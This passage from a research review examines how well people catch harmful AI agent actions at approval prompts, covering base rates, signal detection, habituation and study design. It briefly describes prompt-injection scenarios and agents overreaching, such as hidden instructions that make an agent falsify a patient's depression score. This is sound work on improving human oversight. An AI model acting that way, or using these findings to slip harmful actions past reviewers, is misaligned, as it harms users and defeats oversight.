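| Tang and colleagues, supervising | Finishing or leaving the task without falling for the manipulation | About 69% by letting the video play |

The same person can also succeed by one measure and fail by another. A traveller who thinks a fare looks odd and books the ride anyway has noticed the problem, but would be counted as missing it if judged only by their response to an approval prompt.

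Catch rates from studies in which people knew to look aren't a fair baseline either. With the plain prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught harmful actions at about three times the testers' rate, but each volunteer faced several harmful actions, most of which depended on earlier steps, while each tester saw a single planted command that was meant to be obviously dangerous. To measure the effect of telling people to look, a researcher would have to give the same prompts to two randomly chosen groups and tell only one of them to watch for harmful actions.

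An invoice study could record all three kinds of outcome for each participant: whether they clicked to approve or refuse, how they answered an open question about anything unusual, and what had reached the test inbox by the end of the session, including anything the agent sent after a refusal.

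## How does the share of harmful actions affect what people catch?

The base rate is the share of proposed actions that are harmful, and studies of agents have used very different base rates. Half of the actions that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers judged were harmful, but an accountant who has an agent reconcile invoices every month might not see a harmful proposal all year.

| Study | Harmful items shown to each person | Base rate |
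|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 actions | 50% |
| Yan, people decided on every action | 7 of 18 actions | 39% |
| Yan, AI model allowed some actions first | 7 of 10 actions | 70% |
| Yan, people set rules first | 5.7 of 10.9 actions, on average | 52% |
| scalex.dev game | Varied | About 34% |
| *Are You Sure?* | 3 of 3 tasks | 100% of tasks |
| Anthropic | 1 prompt per session | Under 2% in sessions of more than 50 prompts |

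Nobody appears to have published how often agents propose harmful actions in ordinary use, but the rate is probably far below most of these. The game's author warns that such threats rarely appear in daily work. At Gusto, one of the companies Anthropic describes, about 10% of sessions included an action the classifier blocked. A session can contain dozens of actions, so the share of actions blocked must be much smaller, and some blocks were presumably mistakes. Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts, but that figure doesn't show how common harmful actions are, because it leaves out harmful actions they approved and includes harmless ones they didn't want.

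### Rare targets are easy to miss

Psychologists have studied this problem mostly with visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a picture of luggage. In 2005, when Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reduced the share of pictures that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare is called the prevalence effect.

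The effect is a concern in hospitals and airports because the targets there are rare. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women. Older research on vigilance also found that people miss rare signals, but those signals appeared only briefly. A mammogram or an approval prompt stays on the screen until the person viewing it moves on, so looking away at the wrong moment can't explain why someone misses a harmful action.

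People might miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from other things (lower sensitivity, d′) or more willing to answer "nothing there" (a change in response bias, c). In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, participants found 58% of targets when half of the displays had one and 40% when a tenth did, while false alarms fell from 2% to 0.4%. Calculated from these averages, d′ barely changes (about 2.3 to 2.4) while c rises from 0.9 to 1.5, so participants could recognise the targets equally well but wanted more evidence before reporting one.

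That pattern is typical. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, c moved towards "nothing there" by 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). d′ differed by only 0.13, and the interval included zero. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in c, which suggests the true average is below 1.80. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Some individual experiments, including *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, do find a small loss of sensitivity, but the change in c was still much larger.

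### Leaning towards approval can be sensible

If harmful actions are rare, a person who wants to make as few mistakes as possible *should* lean towards approval. Suppose that missing a harmful action costs k times as much as refusing a harmless one, and that p is the base rate. Under signal detection theory, the best cut-off is then:

c = (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p) / (p × k)]

If the base rate is 50% and missing a harmful action is as bad as a wrongful refusal, the best c is 0, so the person should lean neither way. If the two errors are still equally bad but the base rate is 1%, the best c is 2.6 at the d′ of 1.77 that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers reached with the consequence summary. A person who adopts that c will catch about 4% of harmful actions. At the same base rate, the best c returns to 0 if missing a harmful action is 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

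When harmful actions are rare, people who understand the prompts can therefore still catch only a small share of them because they think mistakes have little consequence, as participants in a test environment may.

### Does the effect apply to approval prompts?

In visual search, people know what they are looking for, such as a letter T among Ls, but a user at an approval prompt has to decide what counts as harmful. Rarity can have the opposite effect on this kind of judgment. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people began to include more doubtful cases in it. By analogy, a user who hasn't seen a harmful email for weeks might start to worry about an odd file name.

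Feedback seems to determine how people respond when targets are rare. Drivers looking for road hazards and people matching unfamiliar faces missed rare targets more often than common ones only when they received feedback. In visual search, feedback after every decision increased the shift in the decision criterion, c, by almost a standard deviation.

Approval prompts give uneven feedback. If a user refuses a harmless action, they immediately see the agent stall. If the user approves the invoice email, the reconciliation finishes and nothing looks wrong, although the auditor now has the raw rows. This feedback rewards approval whether or not the action was harmful, so it could produce an even stronger leaning toward approval than the accurate feedback in the laboratory. No agent study appears to have tested this.

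Email is closer to an agent's work than luggage screening is, but the evidence from email studies conflicts. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people simulated clerical work with 300 emails, some containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of each group's messages. They were significantly more likely to succeed in the 1% group, and accuracy fell faster as attacks became rarer.

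The small sample makes this result less certain. According to the security company Kaspersky, the study had 33 participants, all students. Each person in the 1% group saw three attacks, so if the groups were equal in size, that group's result came from 33 decisions by 11 people.

In a master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) tried to replicate the finding with real emails and a larger set of messages. Phishing emails made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the total, depending on the group. Miss rates, sensitivity and response bias did not differ significantly between the groups. People in the 1% group again judged few phishing emails each, so the study could have missed an effect, but the result is a reason not to assume that the figures from visual search carry over.

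Agent studies offer only weak evidence on this question, and no published experiment appears to vary the base rate of harmful actions at approval prompts while holding everything else constant. In Yan's study, the group whose prompts an AI model had screened saw the highest share of overreach, 70%, and approved 46% of it. People who decided on every action saw 39% and approved 40% of it. The prevalence effect would predict a lower approval rate in the group that saw more overreach, but the difference is small enough to be chance, and the groups also saw different numbers of prompts. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varies how many errors an AI makes, but it measures how much people keep using the AI, not whether they catch the errors.

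Sawyer and Hancock's result led them to warn of a "prevalence paradox". As automatic defences stop more attacks, the remaining ones become rarer and people become more likely to miss them. Whether this applies to an agent depends on which actions the automatic check removes. A classifier that blocks dangerous commands and passes the rest to the user lowers the share of harmful actions among the prompts. The AI model in Yan's study raised that share by allowing eight necessary actions without asking the user. If rarity does harm people's judgement, the second arrangement is better for their judgement, provided that the model doesn't also allow harmful actions.

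### What a refusal means when harm is rare

Even if people kept exactly the same catch rate and false refusal rate at every base rate, their refusals would mean something different. Let H be the catch rate, F the false refusal rate and p the base rate. The share of refused actions that are really harmful is:

pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

With the consequence summary, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had a catch rate of 75.8% and a false refusal rate of 14.2%. At a base rate of 50%, this gives 0.379 / (0.379 + 0.071), or 84%. The same two rates give very different answers elsewhere:

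| Base rate | Refused actions that are harmful | Wrongful refusals per harmful action caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 0.2 |
| 34% | 73% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 37% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 5% | 19 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 187 |

Suppose an accountant answers 50 prompts a day and 1% of them are harmful. At these rates, the accountant would wrongly refuse seven actions a day, stop a harmful one every two or three days, and let a harmful one through about every eight days. At the study's median of 33 seconds per decision, reading the prompts would take nearly half an hour a day.

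Almost every action the accountant refuses turns out to be harmless, and the agent then has to be restarted. Few people would tolerate this for long, and the obvious response is to refuse less often. If the accountant wanted just half of all refusals to be justified, and could tell harmful actions from harmless ones no better than before, the catch rate would have to fall from 76% to about 9%. A catch rate measured when half the actions are harmful is therefore unlikely to hold in daily use, even if users understand each prompt as well as the volunteers did.

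Better sensitivity helps a great deal. With a d′ of 3 instead of 1.77, the accountant could catch about 71% of harmful actions with half of all refusals justified. Automatic checks may have an advantage here. Anthropic earlier reported that its classifier, in real use, blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of harmful ones. At those rates, if 1% of actions were harmful, about two-thirds of its blocks would be correct.

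### Four causes that look alike

Suppose a user catches fewer harmful actions in the second hour than in the first. The user may have learned that harmful actions are rare. Habituation is another possible cause, meaning that people respond less to something simply because they have seen it many times. The user may also be tired, or may have come to trust this particular agent. All four produce the same fall in the catch rate, but different changes would counteract them.

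| Cause | What has built up | What should bring the catch rate back |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Experience of few harmful actions | A run of harmful actions |
| Habituation | Repetition of the same prompt | A prompt that looks different |
| Tiredness | Time spent working | A break |
| Learned trust | A good record by this agent | An agent with no record, or a visible mistake |

The best evidence for habituation comes from the pop-up experiment by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and their colleagues, in which repetition made people much less likely to respond to a change in the message. Repetition can have this effect whether or not any of the earlier messages were harmful. A longer or more detailed prompt might therefore help at first and then stop helping as people get used to it.

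It is hard to show that people miss threats because they are tired. In the scalex.dev game, players missed fewer threats after the first couple of commands and then missed more towards the end, however many commands they got through. A game lasted only one minute, so they can hardly have been tired. The author suggests that they hurried as time ran out. Testers who want to finish a paid session might hurry too.

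Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI before their experiment. One described learning to trust the system after checking its work at first: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another said that discovering an invented citation had "snapped me out of it". The experiment gave some support to the second account, since participants did better on silent defects immediately after a visible failure.

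People who trust an AI can be misled when its suggestions are wrong. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. But every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the study can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the later errors. People may follow a wrong suggestion even when the system has no track record.

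The effects of rarity and trust are the hardest to separate, because an agent that seldom proposes anything harmful is a reliable agent. A researcher can separate them by changing who is responsible for the harm. If participants learn that the harmful proposals come from attackers' documents, the agent's good record is weaker evidence that its next proposal is safe.

### When attention drifts

A prevalence effect may come from mind wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls 1,420 times. Targets appeared on 10% of trials for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the trials, participants said whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and minds wandered more on target trials in the group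 with rare targets. In most of the analyses, the base rate explained few of the missed targets beyond what mind wandering already explained.

The researchers don't conclude that rarity has no direct effect, since some of their models fitted almost equally well. They also didn't assign people to daydream, so a third factor such as boredom could have caused both the mind-wandering and the misses. Still, the finding matters for approval prompts, because clearer wording won't help if users have stopped reading them.

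Researchers can't distinguish inattention from a greater willingness to approve using the catch rate alone, but false refusals can help. In the earlier example, the user has a catch rate of 75.8% and a false refusal rate of 14.2%. If the user approves half of all prompts without reading them and judges the rest as before, both rates halve, to 37.9% and 7.1%, and the d′ calculated from them falls from 1.77 to 1.16. If the user instead reads every prompt but demands more evidence of harm before refusing, the catch rate can fall to the same 37.9% with d′ unchanged, but the false refusal rate then drops to 1.9%.

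### The fall from 17% to 5%

In Anthropic's study, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic presents this as people doing worse as sessions get longer, and writes that manual review can become habitual.

The size of the late group is unpublished, but the other figures limit it. If the refusal rate never exceeded 17%, an overall rate of 13.6% means that at most about 300 of the 1,053 testers were in the late group, where 5% refused. That would be about 15 refusals in a group of 300, or five in a group of 100. The difference between 17% and 5% is likely to be real with 300 testers and still fairly likely to be with 100, but the 5% could be off by several points.

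Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the same person's early and late decisions on such commands can't be compared. The decline is a difference between testers who saw the command early and testers who saw it late. Anthropic writes that the swap came "partway through each session" but doesn't say how it chose the moment. If it chose the position at random, and every tester stayed long enough to reach it, the two groups should have been similar to begin with.

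If not, the groups may have differed from the start. Suppose the swap came after half an hour. Testers who clicked "yes" without reading would have got through more prompts by then than testers who read each one, so the careless testers would end up in the late group even if nobody's attention had slipped. Random positions don't entirely solve the problem. A tester whose whole session had 30 prompts could never see a command placed after the fiftieth, and testers with longer sessions may have had different tasks or worked differently. Yan used two orders of actions so that the overreach didn't cluster at the end of the day.

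The classifier's steady rate suggests that the late commands were not harder to recognise, since it would probably have missed more of them if they were. The steady rate does not rule out that the late testers were less careful people, because the classifier assessed only the commands.

Even if the decline did happen within people, all four causes would fit it. After 50 prompts, a tester has seen many harmless commands and the same box many times, has been working for a while, and has an agent with a spotless record. Anthropic also hasn't published how often testers refused ordinary prompts at each stage. If they refused 3% throughout, d′ fell from 0.93 to 0.24, and testers almost stopped telling dangerous commands from ordinary ones. If the rate fell from 3% to 0.5%, d′ stayed the same and testers only became more willing to approve. Publishing those refusal counts would do more to identify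 the cause than running another thousand testers through the same design.

Whatever the cause of the decline, it means that the 13.6% average depends on where Anthropic placed the swaps. The figure would have been nearer 17% if every swap had come at the start, and nearer 5% if every swap had come after 50 prompts.

### Raising the base rate on purpose

One proposed remedy is to show people more targets. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Wolfe's group in which a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets during the long periods that followed, when targets were rare. An agent could similarly show an occasional harmless test prompt that looks dangerous, then tell the user whether they caught it.

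*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 290 people classified images of blood cells on a commercial platform. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the unlabelled images that the platform wanted classified. The platform mixed these with images whose answers were known, on which people received feedback and competed for prizes. When 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. When half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, misses fell and false alarms rose.

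The remedy thus moved people's cut-off. In cancer screening, more false alarms may be acceptable in exchange for more catches. But in the approval-prompt example above, users already wrongly refuse 19 actions for each harmful one they catch, and test prompts would add to those refusals. Test prompts also take up time. In the blood-cell experiment, a third of all the images were there for feedback.

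Other remedies also have drawbacks. Giving people false feedback that exaggerates their misses makes them more cautious, but deceiving users this way would be hard to defend in a product. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduce the effect, but it isn't clear who would pay users for correctly refusing emails. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials, which are extra cases with known answers, was no better than having two people screen each case.

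Adding reviewers can increase misses if the majority decides. In earlier laboratory data that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students missed 51.1% of cancerous cells when only 10% of the cells were cancerous, although they knew the proportion. A majority vote of seven students missed slightly more than a single student did, because most of them tended to judge cells non-cancerous.

### Designs that allow for rarity

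Showing each person one planted action, late in a session, comes closest to ordinary use. In the invoice study, every participant might answer 60 prompts, with the raw-rows email randomly assigned beforehand to come 10th, 30th or 60th. A random half of participants would get the totals version instead, at the same position, which gives a false refusal rate for each stage. The researcher should report how many people left before reaching their assigned position, since impatient people may leave first. A serious drawback is that about half an hour of answering prompts produces only one usable response per person.

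The only direct test of whether rarity affects what people catch is to give different groups different base rates. Three groups could each answer 100 prompts, of which 2, 10 or 50 are harmful. The last two harmful actions could be identical in every group and appear at the same positions, with only the earlier prompts varying, and the researcher would compare the groups on those two actions. Comparing all the harmful actions would be wasteful, because the first group would need 25 times as many people as the third to produce the same number of responses to harmful actions. The researcher would also have to decide whether to give accurate feedback, the lopsided feedback of ordinary use, or none, because the effect of rarity may depend on the feedback.

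When half the actions are harmful, participants will soon work out what the study is about. This awareness is part of how a high base rate affects what people catch, so researchers can't remove it, but they can ask all participants afterwards what share of the actions they thought were harmful. Participants' beliefs can also change while the base rate stays the same. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been told that an AI could make mistakes later reported noticing errors, compared with 82% of those who hadn't been told.

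Long sessions let researchers measure individuals at realistic base rates, but they take a lot of each person's time. To see six harmful actions at a base rate of 1%, a person must answer 600 prompts. That takes about five and a half hours with the consequence summary, or almost three with the plain prompt. Spreading the work over a week would limit tiredness, but it would also give people more time to drop out or learn to trust the agent.

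To find out why catches decline, researchers can change one thing just before the late planted action. Some participants would take a ten-minute break, some would see the prompt in a new layout, some would be told that a different agent had taken over, and the rest would carry on as before. If only the break helped, the likely cause would be tiredness, and if only the new layout helped, it would be habituation. Each change interrupts the work, which may briefly make people more alert, so another group should get an interruption that changes nothing else. The study would then need five groups, each large enough to detect a change in a catch rate that may start at 5%.

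## What changes when participants know they are being tested?

Someone who expects harmful proposals will probably read an approval prompt more closely than an accountant who just wants the invoices reconciled. Unlike the accountant, participants in a study may know that researchers are recording how they work with an agent. They may also know that the study is about security, or even that some of the agent's proposals are harmful, which gives them reason to suspect every prompt.

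Participants in agent studies could often work out more than the researchers told them.

| Study | What participants learned from the researchers | What else could have alerted them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | They were taking part in a coding study and someone was evaluating them | The dangerous command itself |
| *Are You Sure?* | They would do everyday and professional tasks with an agent | Earlier questions about spotting AI errors, warnings, and task questionnaires that described the attacks |
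| Yan | The study concerned collaboration with an AI assistant | Earlier questions about assistants doing things nobody had requested |
| Hossain and colleagues | Their job was to approve or deny an agent's proposals | Six harmful proposals out of 12 |
| scalex.dev game | Their job was to approve or deny commands | A penalty after each mistake |

Yan's consent text didn't mention overreach. But before the simulated day, participants answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own, and five of the questions described something the user hadn't requested. In one, the assistant buys an optional extra for the user's trip.

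Six of the seven overreach actions closely resembled these examples. People approved the exception, the call to the airport, far more often than any of the others, but it was also the most innocent, so the questions may not explain the difference. Still, participants had thought about most kinds of overreach just before they saw them, which real users usually haven't done.

People can also miss what researchers tell them. In *Are You Sure?*, only 24% of participants in the basic condition noticed the opening warning. A consent form or an opening notice is therefore weak evidence of what participants believed while they worked.

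### Cues and expectations

In 1962, the psychologist Martin Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that reveal an experiment's hypothesis to participants, who use them to work out how a good participant should behave. Orne had been looking for a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. He gave participants about 2,000 sheets of random digits to add up, and in one version told them to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next. They kept going for hours and explained afterwards that they had taken the task for something like an endurance test.

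An approval study also contains cues about its purpose. A participant who decides the study is about caution may reject a harmless email the agent proposes, in order to look careful. Another may decide it is about getting work done with AI and approve everything.

Demand characteristics can affect ratings too. All participants in *Are You Sure?* rated the tasks as at least moderately realistic, and the paper treats this as evidence that the low noticing rates reflect real behaviour. But after 40 minutes on a researcher's platform, participants may have given higher ratings out of politeness. People can also find a task realistic while remembering throughout that they are in a study.

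Expectancy effects arise when someone's expectations help produce the result. In an experiment by Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode, students who believed their rats came from a clever strain recorded better maze performances than students who believed the opposite, although the rats were ordinary. Similarly, a researcher who designed a new approval prompt might explain it more enthusiastically than the alternative, or mark its users' free-text answers more generously.

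Participants' expectations can also affect their behavior. A participant who is told they will use the "safer" prompt may relax, or may look harder for problems because the name suggests there are some. Researchers can limit these effects by having software give everyone the same instructions and by not telling either group that another prompt exists.

### What happens when researchers reveal the purpose

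The most direct evidence comes from research on phishing. In *Phishing for the Truth*, Parsons, Mccormac and colleagues (2013) asked 117 people to play a role and manage 50 emails. They told only half of the participants that the study was testing whether they could identify phishing. The informed participants handled phishing emails significantly better and took longer to decide.

The researchers found that informed participants were better at telling phishing emails from real ones. They didn't do better simply by treating more emails as suspicious, because they showed no greater bias towards calling an email phishing.

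An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that uninformed people catch 50% of phishing emails and wrongly reject 10% of real ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.28. After learning the purpose, they catch 70%. The false refusal rate shows what changed:

| What changed | Catch rate | False refusal rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
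| Only willingness to refuse | 70% | 22% | 1.28 | 0.12 |
| Only sensitivity | 70% | 4% | 2.33 | 0.64 |

Parsons and colleagues describe a result of the kind in the bottom row, so awareness seems to work differently from rarity, which mainly changes response bias (c). An agent study that tells participants some actions will be harmful, and also makes half of them harmful, could overestimate both how well users recognise harm and how willing they are to refuse.

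The informed participants took longer, so they may have left fewer emails unread, which raises d′ on its own. The announcement may also have led them to use knowledge they already had. Their higher d′ therefore doesn't mean that they knew more about phishing. Participants with formal training in information systems did worse overall, so technical education didn't have the same effect as the announcement.

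Even the uninformed participants knew they were in an experiment, so the comparison can't show how that knowledge affected them. They also had 50 emails in which to guess the study's purpose, which may have made the two groups more alike. *The design of phishing studies*, which reports a role-play experiment that also had 117 participants, warns that priming participants and the choice of emails both limit how far such results generalise.

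Parsons and colleagues' announcement revealed that the study was about phishing and implied that some of the emails would be phishing. An agent study could separate the effects of these two pieces of information by telling one group that the study is about security and another that some actions are harmful. It could also tell a third group how many actions are harmful. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* similarly varied, in one experiment, whether participants knew the base rate of phishing emails.

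### Saying and doing

Instead of staging an attack, researchers sometimes show people a message and ask what they would do. In *Asking for a Friend*, Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues (2018) compared such answers with people's actual behaviour. They found 11 messages that had asked people to update software such as Firefox or Adobe Reader, and records of when 517,932 computers installed those updates. They showed each of 2,092 survey respondents one of the messages. They asked some respondents how soon they would update, and others what they would recommend to a friend.

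People tended to advise a friend to update immediately. Respondents who answered for themselves typically said they would update within a week. According to the records, most users took up to a few weeks.

This pattern suggests that respondents asked about other people say what they think one ought to do. In an agent study, "Should this accountant approve the email?" may therefore get more cautious answers than "Would you approve it?", which may still get more cautious answers than an actual approval prompt.

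Researchers can allow for an exaggeration if it is consistent. The survey also correctly identified some influences on how quickly people updated. In both the survey and the records, people who usually updated quickly installed the update in question sooner, although the survey overstated this link.

But for details of the message, such as its length or whether it mentioned a restart, Redmiles and colleagues found no systematic relationship between survey answers and behaviour. Respondents may not have read the messages carefully, or may not have known which details influence them. This makes it hard to choose between two approval prompts by survey, since the prompts may differ only in such details.

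The survey respondents and the computer owners were different people, and the records were at least five years older than the survey. Redmiles and colleagues found only a small effect of time within the records, and its direction varied by program. They also left out respondents who said they would never install the update, because the records covered only computers that eventually installed it. The comparison therefore concerns how quickly people update and provides little evidence about whether they refuse to.

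Some people are more inclined than others to give answers that make them look responsible. Abels (2025) offers a 13-item scale that measures this tendency in answers about security and privacy. It correlates only moderately (0.43) with an established general scale, so people who exaggerate their good behaviour in general don't always do so about security and privacy. A researcher could use the scale to check whether participants with high scores claim to read prompts more often than their clicks suggest, but it can't correct the click data.

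### Awareness can also make people less careful

People in a study may expect the researchers to protect them. Orne and Frederick Evans tested this in the 1960s by telling people to pick up a venomous snake and to reach into acid. Many tried, and said afterwards they had been sure the researchers wouldn't let them come to harm. A participant who sees a command that would delete everything on a computer could reason the same way, especially in a test environment where they have nothing of their own to lose.

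Security warnings may also reassure people. In *Are You Sure?*, participants who saw reminders or alerts but missed the attack often reported more trust in agents afterwards.

The other reason participants are careless is that they want to finish. Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*, note that people in laboratory studies may be more likely to disregard a warning if it gets in the way of their task. Real users want to finish too, so this distorts the results only if participants feel more pressure to finish than users do at work.

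The effect of knowing they are being tested may well be stronger for paid participants on recruitment platforms. *Are You Sure?* required its 303 participants to have an approval rate of at least 98% from earlier studies, and it excluded seven people for failing to follow task instructions. Such participants might think that refusing to let an agent continue counts as failing the task, and they could lose future work if their submission is rejected.

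These quality checks also change who is in the sample. *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study* (2021) compares groups of participants who differed in honesty and attention, using 300 people from each of two recruitment platforms, and finds that screening by attention introduces demographic bias. As the title suggests, a study of what people overlook also needs to include careless participants.

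In *Are You Sure?*, excluding people after the study probably made little difference. The researchers removed 26 of 329 people, nine of them for finishing in under half the expected time. If all 26 had done three tasks and noticed nothing, including them would have lowered the overall noticing rate from 14.1% to 13.0%. The effect of requiring a 98% approval rate is unknown, because people below it never took part.

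The evidence that awareness raises vigilance is stronger than the evidence that it lowers it. Parsons and colleagues compared informed and uninformed people on the same task, while the evidence for lower vigilance comes mostly from other kinds of experiment and from participants' explanations. The effect may also depend on what participants know. Telling people that harmful items are present probably makes them more careful. Knowing only that they are in a study could make them more careful because they feel watched, or less careful because they trust the researchers to protect them. The 13.6% catch rate among Anthropic's testers could therefore be higher or lower than the rate among ordinary users.

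### Keeping the purpose hidden

A cover story gives participants a believable purpose other than the real one. Kaiser and colleagues told 40 students that they were studying how people do research and use search engines. The students looked up four facts, and warnings about disinformation appeared in only two of the searches. The first search had no warning, so that the study began as described. A cover story becomes less useful after the first surprise, because a student who has seen one warning may expect another.

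The students could also switch to a second website, so they never had to click through a warning to finish. An invoice study could copy this by letting participants send the totals themselves if they refuse the agent's email. But refusing would then be easier than it is at work, and people may refuse for convenience. In a follow-up with 238 people, Kaiser and colleagues found that full-page warnings changed behaviour, but that comprehension didn't appear to affect how much.

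A cover story can also last for weeks. Hakim (2020) describes phishing studies in which researchers send fake attacks to people's homes or offices. In some, participants had agreed to install a browser plug-in that the researchers said they needed to track daily internet use. By the time an attack arrives, the participant may have stopped thinking about the study.

Neutral tutorials teach people to use the agent without mentioning security. The tutorial in *Are You Sure?* encouraged a natural, task-oriented mindset. This avoids suggesting that an attack is coming, but it may also give participants a reason to ignore anything outside the task. A safer tutorial would show how to approve an action, refuse it and open a file, with equal attention to each.

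After the tasks, researchers should ask open questions before specific ones. "What happened while you were working?" gives away less than "Did you notice anything unusual?", which gives away less than "Did you see that the file contained individual rows?" Once participants have read the last question, researchers can learn little from their answers to the other two. If there are several tasks, all the open questions should come before any specific one, although participants may have forgotten the first task by the time they are asked about it.

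Even an open question about "anything unusual" can produce reports of its own, because it suggests that there was something to find. Researchers therefore need clean control sessions, in which the agent behaves honestly and participants answer the same questions. Let R be the share of people who report something after an attack and r the share who do so after a clean session. If false reports are equally likely in both, the correction for guessing gives the share who noticed because of the attack:

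(R − r) / (1 − r)

In the basic condition of *Are You Sure?*, R was 8.6% of tasks. The corrected figure would be about 7% if people had also reported something unusual in 2% of clean tasks, and about 3% if they had done so in 6%. Either is possible because the study had no clean tasks.

An alert that interrupts the task signals that something may be wrong, so a participant could answer "Unsure" without having seen any problem. To measure this, researchers would need a second kind of control for the alert condition, in which some participants see the same alert when the agent has done nothing wrong.

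### Did participants guess?

In a suspicion check, researchers ask participants at the end what they think the study was about. Some will hide their suspicions to avoid spoiling the results or losing their pay, and others will claim they knew all along.

Excluding everyone who guessed the study's purpose can badly distort the results when the study includes a planted action, because catching the action makes the purpose easier to guess. Suppose 30 of 200 participants refuse the raw-rows email, a catch rate of 15%. Afterwards, 20 of the 30 say the study was about security, as do ten of the 170 who approved the email. Excluding these 30 suspicious participants removes most of the people who understood the email, and the catch rate falls to 6% (ten of the remaining 170).

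Participants who received the harmless version provide a better check. If many of them also guessed that the study was about security, something other than the planted action must have revealed its purpose. The researcher should report the catch rate with and without suspicious participants, and ask those participants when they became suspicious, although their memories may be unreliable.

It also helps to ask participants whether they behaved as they normally would. Redmiles and colleagues describe a password study by Fahl and colleagues in which 46% of participants created passwords that matched their real-world behaviour. The match improved when the researchers excluded people who said they hadn't behaved normally.

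Researchers can vary participants' awareness and measure the difference instead of trying to remove it. In the invoice study, they would randomly assign participants to three groups. The first would hear only that the study is about working with agents, the second that it is about security, and the third that some proposals break the user's instructions. Half of each group would receive the raw-rows email and half the version with totals, so the researchers could calculate d′ and c for each group. Only the first planted action should count, because it may alert the uninformed participants to the test.

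If the uninformed group caught 15% of the raw-rows emails and the fully informed group caught 50%, the difference would measure the effect of the announcement. The rate in ordinary use could still be below 15%, because people who know that researchers are recording them may be more attentive than they are at their own desks.

### The ethics of deception

Researchers who hide a study's purpose usually ask an ethics board to review the plan, tell participants as much as they can without revealing it, and explain the rest afterwards. *Are You Sure?* had ethics board approval, let participants withdraw without penalty, and disclosed the attacks at the end. Yan, who worked independently without access to a board, obtained consent but no formal review. The simulated day involved no real accounts. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention an ethics review or an explanation afterwards.

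As a compromise, the consent form can say that the researchers will explain part of the study's purpose only at the end. This is more honest, but it may make participants look for the hidden part. Either way, participants should be able to withdraw their data once they know the full purpose, since that is their first chance to make an informed decision. If participants who were fooled withdraw more often than others, the catch rate will look too high, so researchers should report how many withdrew.

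Someone who approved a destructive command may feel foolish after learning the truth about the study, or worry that they won't be paid. Researchers should quickly explain that nothing harmful ran, that payment doesn't depend on the answer, and that many others made the same choice. The content of a task can also cause distress. In one scenario in *Are You Sure?*, hidden instructions made the agent exaggerate a patient's score on a depression questionnaire. A consent form can mention that a task deals with mental health without revealing the manipulation.

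The explanation also needs to reach participants who didn't notice what the agent did wrong, because they might otherwise leave trusting agents more than before. At the end of a paid session, they may skim it as they skimmed the prompts. Asking them to describe the agent's error in a sentence would show whether they had read the explanation.

People who learn that researchers deceived them may be suspicious in the next study. Many experimental economics laboratories ban deception for this reason. The problem could grow quickly in agent research because studies often recruit from the same platforms. In *Are You Sure?*, more than 90% of participants who noticed an attack after seeing reminders or alerts said they would be more cautious with agents in future. This caution is good for them, but it makes them less typical of users in later studies.

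Researchers can make participants less likely to suspect a test by withholding some facts but stating no false ones, and by excluding people who have taken part in similar studies. Participants may still warn one another online, so it is worth asking everyone after the last task whether they had already heard about the study or encountered a hidden test before. Researchers can then compare the catch rate of those who say yes with that of the other participants.

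## What changes when the consequences are not real?

Anthropic's testers worked in a disposable environment, so a tester who fully understood a destructive command could reasonably approve it to continue the task. The study would count that approval the same as one from a tester who had read nothing.

A short calculation shows how much the stakes matter. Suppose that approving a harmless action is worth B to the user, that approving a harmful one costs L, and that refusing is worth nothing either way. Approving is then the better choice as long as the chance of harm is below

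B / (B + L)

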